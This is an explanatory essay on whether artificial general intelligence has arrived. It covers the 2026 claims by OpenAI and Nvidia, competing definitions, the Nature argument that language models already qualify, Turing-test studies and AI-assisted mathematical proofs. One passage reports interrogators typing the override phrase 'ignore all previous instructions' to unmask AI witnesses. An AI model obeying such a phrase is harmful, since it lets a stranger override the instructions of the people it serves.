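# Has artificial general intelligence been reached? Criteria, partial achievement and outside assessment

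## What AGI means and who says it has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose cognitive abilities are as broad as a human's and reach at least a stated human level. Definitions differ on how broad the abilities must be and which human level counts. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, so the claim could be true under one common definition and false under another.

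### The September claims

OpenAI built Astra to operate ordinary software much as an office worker does. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), published on the day of the release, lists the company's examples, which include laying out a printed circuit board, building a city scene in 3D and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. The training run was OpenAI's largest so far, using more than 100,000 graphics processors, and other models helped to supervise it. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, the maximum score on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench and a near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how systems cope with unfamiliar tasks. There was plenty of evidence that Astra was strong, but OpenAI did not specify how strong a system has to be, and at what, to count as AGI.

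Brockman's statements were more hedged than the headlines. Fried writes that he told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account by Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, who also followed the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman did not say that it was. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had given it legal weight) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Yet Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, attributed to OpenAI itself the view that Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, so reports of the launch differed on who was making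 the claim and how strong it was.

Brockman gave the fullest version of his view in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said that things had not gone that way at all. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is partly a forecast about opinion, which could come true because systems improved or because people's thresholds moved, and Brockman does not commit to a threshold of his own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been more dismissive shortly before. According to Information Age, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and said that declaring it would have no significance, but allowed that it was "sort of"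 here.

In a post on 6 September, which Kanchwala's *AGI Has Arrived* reproduces in full, Huang wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI, gave the number of Nvidia processors behind Astra and said that 400,000 more were on their way. He had made a similar announcement in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he took AGI to mean the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). He dropped this criterion in the September post, although it could at least be checked. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the idea remains hypothetical until such a company exists. Between the two announcements, Huang said on an earnings call that the whole milestone was senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026).

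Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He does, since Nvidia sells the processors, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. That incentive doesn't make the claim false, but it makes Huang's confidence poor evidence, so the claim needs support that others can examine. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, by contrast, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

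Marcus's complaint about definitions is the stronger half of his reply, and it also applies to sceptics. Anyone who flatly denies that AGI has arrived needs a criterion for it, just as anyone who announces it does.

### Where the term came from

The goal of building machines with human-level intelligence is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That prediction and many like it failed. By the 1990s most researchers had turned to limited problems with checkable results, such as speech recognition, and many avoided talking about human-level machines for fear of looking foolish. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 when discussing the implications of fully automated military production and operations. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the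 AI company DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel reintroduced and popularized it around 2002.

This small community used "general" to mark a contrast with the narrow programs that the rest of the field was building. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that people who spoke of real thinking machines in those years were seen as nutcases. He and his colleagues expected machines to reach the human level and keep going, and Goertzel still calls that level "an arbitrary point".

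Companies then adopted the term, which changed the stakes. OpenAI's charter made building AGI the company's purpose and defined AGI by economically valuable work. Investors came to treat AGI as a goal to be reached. Musser points out that when a program beat people at chess or Go, researchers used to redefine real intelligence to exclude it, whereas the leading AI companies now have reasons to define it so that their newest product already qualifies. Both habits change the criterion after the result is known, and the remedy is to write the criterion down first.

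In the Stratechery interview, Brockman praised Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which replaced the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test of whether a person conversing with a machine and a human can tell which is which. Turing's test has well-known faults, but a machine can fail it. If AGI is treated as a spiritual concept, it is hard to see what result would show that a machine had not reached it.

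### Breadth and level

Much of the confusion over AGI comes from treating generality and performance level as a single measurement. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, while performance level is how well it does them, usually stated as the percentage of people it outperforms.

A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive, so its performance level is superhuman, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic. The first large language models, programs that learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, would attempt to translate a sentence, summarise a letter, explain a joke or add two numbers, but often did so badly. Musser uses these examples to show that performance and generality are independent. A faster calculator would be no more general, and a language model that attempted more kinds of task at the same poor standard would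 be no closer to human level at any of them.

A usable definition of AGI therefore has to specify both breadth and level. Roughly, an AGI does at least as well as *p* percent of the people in group *G* on at least a share *q* of the tasks in set *T*. *T* and *q* set the breadth, and *p* and *G* set the level. The term "human-level AI" specifies none of the four. The standard is fairly low if *G* is typical adults, *p* is 50 and *T* is questions that a person can answer in writing. It is very high if *G* is skilled professionals, *p* is 90 and *T* is every kind of mental work. Two people can agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI because they have defined these terms differently.

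On the earnings call, Huang said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot. But breadth and level are independent, so reaching human level on certain tasks, as the calculator does, doesn't show that a system is general. Some researchers make a more careful argument based on breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because he emphasizes breadth and requires only a low level of performance.

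Real systems can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look easier, an unevenness called jaggedness. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial tasks an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, though he was predicting this rather than reporting a test. If he is right, a high average would hide these failures, and whether they count against AGI depends on how large a share *q* the definition requires.

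### Ideas that travel with AGI

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. A system could meet most definitions of AGI without coming near it, but people still conflate the two, sometimes within a single argument. Roytburg describes a list of ten requirements that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, to make concrete what a well-educated adult can do. It is reasonable to expect a system to laugh at the right moments in a film and master a new video game within hours, but the list also requires it to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. According to Forrester's analysis, several items on the list belong to superintelligence. That seems right for the screenplay at least, because the standard there is the best writers in the world, and hardly any well-educated adults could meet it.

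These definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, and a performance test does not settle whether the system is conscious. Some academic writers use a different term, "strong AI", for machines with conscious minds. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

Another criterion is economic transformation, which investors care about most. The economist Basil Halperin argues that it would show up in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. His rule of thumb, as Roytburg reports it, is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so growth of 10% a year would put them near 10%. Real rates are far below that, which is decent evidence that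 investors do not expect an explosion of growth. It is much weaker evidence about AGI. A system could match an educated adult on every mental task and still take years to spread through firms because of cost, regulation or a shortage of chips. A narrower system could also raise growth by automating some very valuable activity.

Halperin also denies that AGI has been achieved in the cognitive sense. As an everyday test, he asked a model to move his old playlists from one music service to another. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The example illustrates well what dependable competence would look like. However, he used GPT-5.6, an older model than the one Brockman and Huang were talking about, so the result is weak evidence against their claim.

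### What exactly gets the score

Even with a definition of AGI, testers have to decide whether to test a model or a system. A model is the trained network, a large collection of numbers that turns an input, such as a question or a picture of a screen, into an output. A system is the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and surrounding software. People who use Astra to fill in a spreadsheet are using a system.

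The difference matters for AGI, and memory is the clearest case. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that continual learning might be the real mark of AGI, and observed that AI agents had become far more useful once they could write notes to themselves. Brockman answered that it was a detail whether memories sit inside the network or in a scratchpad that the software keeps. He cared whether the whole system behaves like something that can learn and adapt. His position is reasonable, since people use notebooks too, but a critic can reply that a person without a notebook still learns from yesterday's mistakes. Someone who agrees with Brockman will test the whole system, while someone who agrees with the critic will also want to test the model without its notes.

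A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems, and sometimes people, can take the same test. A high score is direct evidence about those tasks, but a claim about general intelligence needs a further argument, and most of the September disputes are about that argument. Brockman publicised Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that benchmark, called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Walsh thinks that the benchmark covers one part of intelligence and that a single test for general intelligence may never exist. Earlier in the year, Marcus made a related argument in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, saying that benchmark scores, which developers can often game, are not the same as flexibility in the real world.

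The comparison group is the set of people the system is measured against. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised the issue with Information Age when she questioned another of OpenAI's phrases, "generally smarter than humans". "Which humans? Smarter at what?" she asked, as well as under what conditions and with what tools. Johnson concludes that nobody can judge Astra to be AGI, because no definition is stable enough to measure against. This goes a little too far. Without one agreed definition there can be no single verdict, but anyone can still choose a definition, state it, and test Astra against it.

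### Four criteria and three questions

Current definitions of AGI use four kinds of criterion. The first is human-like flexible competence, meaning that the system can handle the range of things a well-educated adult can, including situations nobody prepared it for. The second is a full set of mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, each at a human standard. Fortune (2026) describes a version by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that divides intelligence into ten domains. The third, which underlies the ARC-AGI tests, is efficient learning, or picking up a new task from about as little experience as a person would need. The fourth, used in OpenAI's charter, is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

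A system can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. It might outperform people at most paid work because its developers had trained it on each job at enormous expense, yet be slow to learn a job that was missing from the training. Another system might learn new puzzles as fast as a person but lack the long-term memory that a full set of abilities requires. When an announcement that AGI has arrived doesn't state a criterion, each listener can assume their own.

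Judging the claim that Astra, or any later model, is AGI therefore requires knowing which criterion the claim rests on, how much of that criterion the system meets, and who outside the company that built it can verify this.

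## The argument that existing systems already qualify

The most developed case that AGI already exists came from academics rather than a company. In February 2026, seven months before Brockman's remarks, *Nature* published a comment article by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, and Leon Bergen, who works on linguistics and computer science. They argued that large language models met their criterion for AGI, which was roughly the flexible competence of an individual person. The models at the time were weaker than Astra, so if the argument holds, it also applies to Astra.

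### The premises

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost every cognitive task a human can. According to Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, they require breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary, but people can still recognise that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

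1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, superintelligence or a human-like mechanism.
3. People attribute general intelligence to one another from behaviour, without examining anyone's brain.
4. Current language models behave with comparable breadth and depth, so the same inference applies to them.

Most of the second premise follows from the first. No person is free of error, has mastered every field or is superintelligent, so anyone who demands these things must deny that people are generally intelligent. The claim that general intelligence doesn't require a human-like mechanism needs separate support, because every human has one. The authors support it with imagined cases, such as an alien that communicates by radio and that people would call intelligent without knowing what it was made of. Much of the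 serious criticism concerns this claim.

The third premise relies on what philosophers call inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. If a stranger discusses a novel, repairs a bicycle and works out a tax bill, general intelligence explains all three better than three unrelated skills would. Each observation adds support for that explanation, though none is conclusive alone.

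For language models, the authors arrange the evidence in three tiers of rising difficulty. The Turing-test tier requires basic reading and writing and passable conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, the ability to solve doctorate-level problems in several fields, and competence in creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires breakthroughs that transform a science. In February they held that the best models had met the first two tiers and that general intelligence did not require the third, which few humans meet. Johnson reports Chen's conditional conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

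In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made an earlier version of the argument, with a less demanding standard, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals were already general in the topics they cover, the tasks they attempt, the kinds of input and output they handle, the languages they use, and their "instructability". Instructability is the ability to take on a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "warm" and "cool". Unlike a chess program, which an engineer builds to play chess, a language model can attempt this task without anyone having planned for it.

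Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable. Chen and colleagues keep the 2023 essay's emphasis on breadth and add a claim about how capable the systems are, which makes their argument harder to defend but more interesting if it succeeds.

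### What a pass in the Turing test shows

The evidence for the lowest tier includes *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. (This is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is a fuller version of that paper.

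Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with two hidden witnesses at once, a person and an AI system. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the person, so guessing would produce a rate of 50%. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and, separately, 158 online workers from the platform Prolific. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as a human witness. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

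The researchers mainly tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games they gave the models a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and supplied some background, including recent news. In others the prompt also described a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and the older GPT-4o with the minimal prompt.

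| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A system passes if it is hard to tell from the person. GPT-4.5 with the persona did better than that, beating chance in both groups. LLaMa with the persona beat chance only among the online workers. Its 45% among undergraduates was not significantly below chance, but that result comes from 108 games, so it is fairly modest evidence that the students couldn't tell it from the person.

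The effect of the persona matters most for AGI. GPT-4.5 was the same network with the same knowledge under both prompts, but its win rate doubled when the researchers described a character for it to play. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. A measure of intelligence should not change that much because of an instruction to use slang. It also should not place a machine well above the people it is imitating, as the 73% win rate does.

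The interrogators mostly looked for something other than intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried standard tricks, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did this, and those who did may have been better players anyway.

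Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations because five minutes is short. The 205 new participants, all online workers, played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) reports win rates of 59% for GPT-5, 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA. With the extra time, interrogators usually identified ELIZA as the machine, but they still judged GPT-5 and LLaMa to be the human more than half the time.

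Passing the test therefore shows that a system can pass for a person in a short online chat with a stranger, if someone first tells it what sort of person to be. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Marcus, writing with the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro, objects that Chen and colleagues count success in this test as evidence of AGI. The objection is sound, but it applies only to the bottom tier. The *Nature* argument relies mostly on the expert tier, which does not depend on the Turing test.

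### Whether people are the right standard

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, regards this as the important step. He isn't convinced that Turing would have agreed to it, since Turing's paper asks whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* article, raises a similar worry that human-level intelligence is a set of intertwined abilities, which people easily mistake for a single thing, as the history of intelligence testing shows. The answer to the article's question may then be yes in one sense and no in another.

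This objection makes the first premise less useful but doesn't refute it, since the premise requires only that people can do a wide range of mental tasks, which they plainly can. But if the abilities are separate, a model can match people on many of them and lack others altogether, and saying that it "has general intelligence" doesn't specify which ones it has. Flatly denying that models are generally intelligent has the same problem.

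Another objection is that the comparison with humans is too generous to the models. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on Leiter Reports, another philosophy blog, points out that Chen and colleagues don't require models to match the best number theorists, because no person has mastered every discipline. Yet models have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The commenter suggests comparing performance for the same energy and space, and likens the current comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight.

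A cannonball's path isn't called flight because the ball can't turn, land or take off again, not because it uses a lot of gunpowder. Similarly, a model that does everything a person does but uses a thousand times the energy is still a general intelligence, though an inefficient one. Chen and colleagues make a similar point when they call speed, efficiency and profitability possible outputs of general intelligence rather than part of its definition. The resource objection is strongest where the extra resources replace an ability, for instance where a model was trained on so many similar exam questions that it never needs to work one out.

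### Similar behaviour from a different mechanism

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* replying to the article, Vannacci (2026) denies that people and models are comparable black boxes. He argues that there is an alternative to understanding as an explanation for a model's intelligent behaviour, but not for a person's. Engineers built the model and know that it works by statistical optimisation of token prediction, where a token is a word or part of a word. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain the behaviour without any appeal to understanding, so establishing AGI would require cognitive behaviour that the mechanism could not fully account for.

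The letter identifies a real asymmetry, but its conclusion is too strong. Knowing how they trained the network doesn't tell engineers which procedures it uses to produce a particular answer. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen says that "we do not understand why we were successful". The test is also flawed, because no machine whose workings were fully known could pass it, however capable, and a complete neuroscience would seem to deprive people of intelligence too. Vannacci can reply that people are exempt because the concept of intelligence comes from them. But then the test would apply different standards to people and machines, and the original question was whether there is a good reason to do that.

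Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented at both Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, gives a better version of the objection. A machine could converse perfectly by looking up its replies in an enormous table that stored a suitable one for every possible typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. Intelligence therefore can't just be producing the right outputs. Outputs are evidence of intelligence, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else one knows about where they came from. Similarly, Maudlin says, a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making imitation fruit and some of it might be in the shop.

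The table refutes a definition of intelligence as mere task performance, including the informal one that Chen and colleagues start from. It weakens their inference much less, because no real table could be that large, so a real system that answers new questions well must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible in practice and says that this is beside the point. He is right about the definition, but the impossibility does matter when a real system's answers are used as evidence of intelligence. His point about the fruit still holds. Developers trained language models on human writing, so human-sounding output from a model is weaker evidence than the same output from a person.

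Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves point out that when a person passes a well-made law exam, we reasonably assume they are competent at a range of related tasks. A model's developers may have tuned it to exactly the kind of question on the exam, so the same mark supports a much narrower conclusion. The third premise is true of people partly because someone who can do one thing can usually do related things, and it takes separate evidence to show that this also holds for models.

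Two papers from later in 2026 expand on this weakness. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks leave out some of the structural requirements of general intelligence, so rising scores can't show that a system has met them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible. It rejects the argument that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does because brains are physical systems. Chen and colleagues don't rely on that argument, because they start from what models have actually done. The impossibility claim can therefore challenge their case only through the paper's other contention, that recent audits of benchmarks seriously undermine the evidence.

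Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. Marcus and his colleagues conclude that behaviour is a poor guide to the underlying process. The experiment could equally suggest that behaviour is a useful guide when tests measure enough of it, since the researchers found the difference by examining expressed confidence as well as final ratings. It therefore counts against narrow behavioural tests but not against behavioural evidence in general.

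A similar shift has happened with the claim that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Another commenter at Leiter Reports, who has reviewed research on the internal workings of these networks, says that interpolating within the training data is very hard to distinguish from extrapolating beyond it when the data include much of the internet. The commenter points to studies that identify procedures inside the networks. One example is the induction head, a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item in a prompt and predicts whatever came after it. This procedure is far from human understanding, but it works even for sequences that were not in the training data.

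Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. A critic can object that defining AGI as the performance of tasks assumes that behaviour suffices, which is the point in dispute. This objection is fair if the conclusion is that models understand things as people do, but it has less force if the conclusion is only that they have a certain range of competence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish prescriptive criticisms, which require a system to have a particular construction as well as pass the test, from empirical criticisms, which predict that a system with the wrong construction will fail. An empirical critic can name the tasks the system will fail at, and other people can then test it on them.

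### Autonomy, memory and a body

Other critics accept that intelligence can be inferred from behaviour but point to abilities that models lack. Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user. They reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, and give the example of an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked.

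Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, finds this argument much too hasty. A plausible account of general intelligence includes transferring knowledge between domains, forming new goals when circumstances change, and pursuing them adaptively. An oracle might do none of this, so it might be intelligent without being generally intelligent, and Conner suspects that the argument conflates the two. Part of the disagreement seems to be about what kind of goal general intelligence requires. An employee who never chooses a project but works out how to complete any assigned one is autonomous enough for most purposes. A coding agent that abandons a failed approach and tries another has formed a new subordinate goal, and how well it does this can be tested. If critics mean that a system must also want things of its own, they need to explain which cognitive task a system without such wants would fail.

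Some critics object that models need far more examples than a child does to learn. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays no worse than one who took a year. Elisa Freschi replies at Daily Nous that infants and language models are too different for this comparison, and suggests that babies recognise patterns while models accumulate data. She may be right about the process, but the chess example still shows that a slow learner can reach a high level of performance.

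The comparison doesn't help with retention. A network normally stays fixed after training, so whatever a user teaches it in conversation is lost unless the surrounding software saves it. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists continual learning among six problems that must be solved to reach AGI, though it overstates its case by claiming that language models have made no progress on any of them. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe difficulty forming new memories, and says that such a deficit does not stop someone from being generally intelligent.

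Most people would agree with Duffy that the patient is generally intelligent. But a person with this condition could not learn a new job over six months, which is a cognitive task humans can do, so the patient falls short of "almost every cognitive task". The clear human cases and the informal definition, which Chen and colleagues use side by side, can therefore give different answers. Whether poor retention counts as one low score among many or as a reason not to call a system AGI depends on how a scoring rule treats memory.

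Chen and colleagues answer the objection that general intelligence requires a body by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Similarly, an engineer who lost all movement except that of her eyes, and now spelled out her designs with an eye tracker, would still have general intelligence, so the ability to move is not necessary for having it. But she would have spent decades lifting, dropping and bumping into things, and could still see and hear, so her case doesn't show that a mind could acquire general intelligence without such experience or senses. A person paralysed from birth would be a better test, but even that person feels hunger and watches other people respond to them. Conner makes a similar point about Hawking, that he was an embodied human being throughout.

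On this view, a body might supply feedback from the world and knowledge that nobody writes down. A commenter at Leiter Reports gives an example from law. Researchers find that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, and the commenter's explanation is that models learn from written opinions, which often leave out the decisive reasons. This criticism is empirical because it predicts where models will do badly. It also concerns experience more than having a body, and better records or a long apprenticeship might provide some of what is missing.

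Another difficulty, which Daniel Story notes at Daily Nous, is that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric when critics ask for tasks that involve moving and handling things. A standard based on human abilities is already anthropocentric. Chen and colleagues can restrict AGI to tasks that don't need a body, as many definitions do, but the restriction should be part of the definition from the start, or the set of tasks will shrink whenever a system fails one.

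Each of these replies describes a person who lacks one ability but is still clearly intelligent. Each is persuasive on its own, but a language model without added software lacks all of these abilities at once. It is much less clear whether people would call someone intelligent who had never had a body, retained nothing new and never acted unprompted. We are also confident about the patient and the engineer partly because we know what kind of lives they led before, and a model has no such history.

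### Who moved the goalposts?

Supporters of the argument often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by announcing, after a machine passes a test, that the test never measured real intelligence. Sceptics make the same accusation in return. The hosts of the podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) called the essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed the essay in a long line of breathless predictions going back to the 1960s. In the 2026 reply, Marcus and his co-authors say that AGI originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that some writers have since weakened the definition to strong scores on standard tests.

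Chess deserved to be replaced as a test of general intelligence because people were mistaken about what it measures. Mind Matters (2025) defends the sceptics on replacing it by comparing how the world champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's program Deep Blue became good at the game. Kasparov had to learn chess using the general intelligence he was born with, whereas engineers built Deep Blue to play it. Chess had seemed a good test because no person could play at Kasparov's level without considerable intelligence, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could do so in another way.

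The Turing test is in a similar position now. Jones and Bergen's own data show the other route to passing, a persona prompt combined with interrogators who make small talk. That makes it reasonable to ask for a harder test, and people had called the original too easy long before any machine passed it. Changing only the questions can also be legitimate. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* points out that AI teams tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions, and proposes that judges design tasks without revealing them in advance.

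Setting a stricter test is evasion if nobody can say how the system got round the old one, or if the comparison group would fail the new one, as well-educated adults would if asked to write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Critics can guard against the suspicion of evasion by naming the next test before anyone has run it and saying what a pass would establish. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept a version of this, saying that critics who devise new tests are doing useful work and that people should amend a test that turns out to be insufficient.

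Those who say that AGI has arrived also change the standard if they relax a requirement after a system has failed it. Marcus and his co-authors have a reasonable case about the original meaning of AGI, because early definitions included adaptation to unfamiliar situations, which a list of exam results doesn't establish. But they also require autonomous goal-directed behaviour, which Chen and colleagues explicitly reject as a requirement. The two sides disagree about the definition, and neither is being evasive merely by keeping to its own.

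### What the mathematical results add

In February, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro responded to reports that language models had solved open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They argued that the models had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. Results later that year made this argument harder to defend. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months in which OpenAI's models resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, then the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and then produced 706 significant results that were released together in October.

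On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the points at which a particular function equals zero, and it tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that even one more Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

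The Riemann hypothesis is well known, and the training data could not have contained a proof of it. The result is therefore strong evidence against the simple parrot objection that models must fail at anything truly new. Mathematicians have only begun to read the proof, so it is not yet clear whether it contains new ideas or an immense recombination of old ones. The proof is also arguably, in one field, the kind of breakthrough that Chen and colleagues put in their superhuman tier.

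It is harder to say how much of this belongs to Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So an expert chose the problem and guided the work, supplying some of the autonomy that critics find missing in AI. The write-up was much less impressive than the proof. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Finding a proof and explaining one are closely related abilities, at least in people, so the gap between them here shows uneven ability even within a single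 subject.

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wonder whether the proof is the start of superintelligence. Superintelligence, like AGI, implies ability in many domains, but the proof is a result in only one. Williams suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check an answer completely, which it can't do for a wedding plan.

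Unlike Deep Blue, Claude is a general-purpose model that can also draft a letter or summarise a report. But it had this breadth before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In February, Chen and colleagues had already counted mathematics among the domains in which models reach a human level, based on olympiad medals. The proof raises the level of performance in that domain but does not add a new one.

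## Whether AGI is a line to cross or a matter of degree

Chen and colleagues gave no threshold for AGI because they thought any threshold would be arbitrary. But announcing that AGI has arrived seems to require one, since it implies that some system crossed a line that the system before it did not.

AGI might be a sharp threshold that exists whether or not anyone has found it, like the boiling point of water. OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, which fits this view. Or AGI might be a cut-off that people choose on a continuous scale, as legislators choose eighteen for the age of adulthood. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) takes this second approach and defines five levels by numeric conditions. Its "Baby AGI" level requires, among other things, that a system retain a project in memory for at least 30 days. The conditions can tighten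 over time, so a system that qualifies one year could fail the next without having changed.

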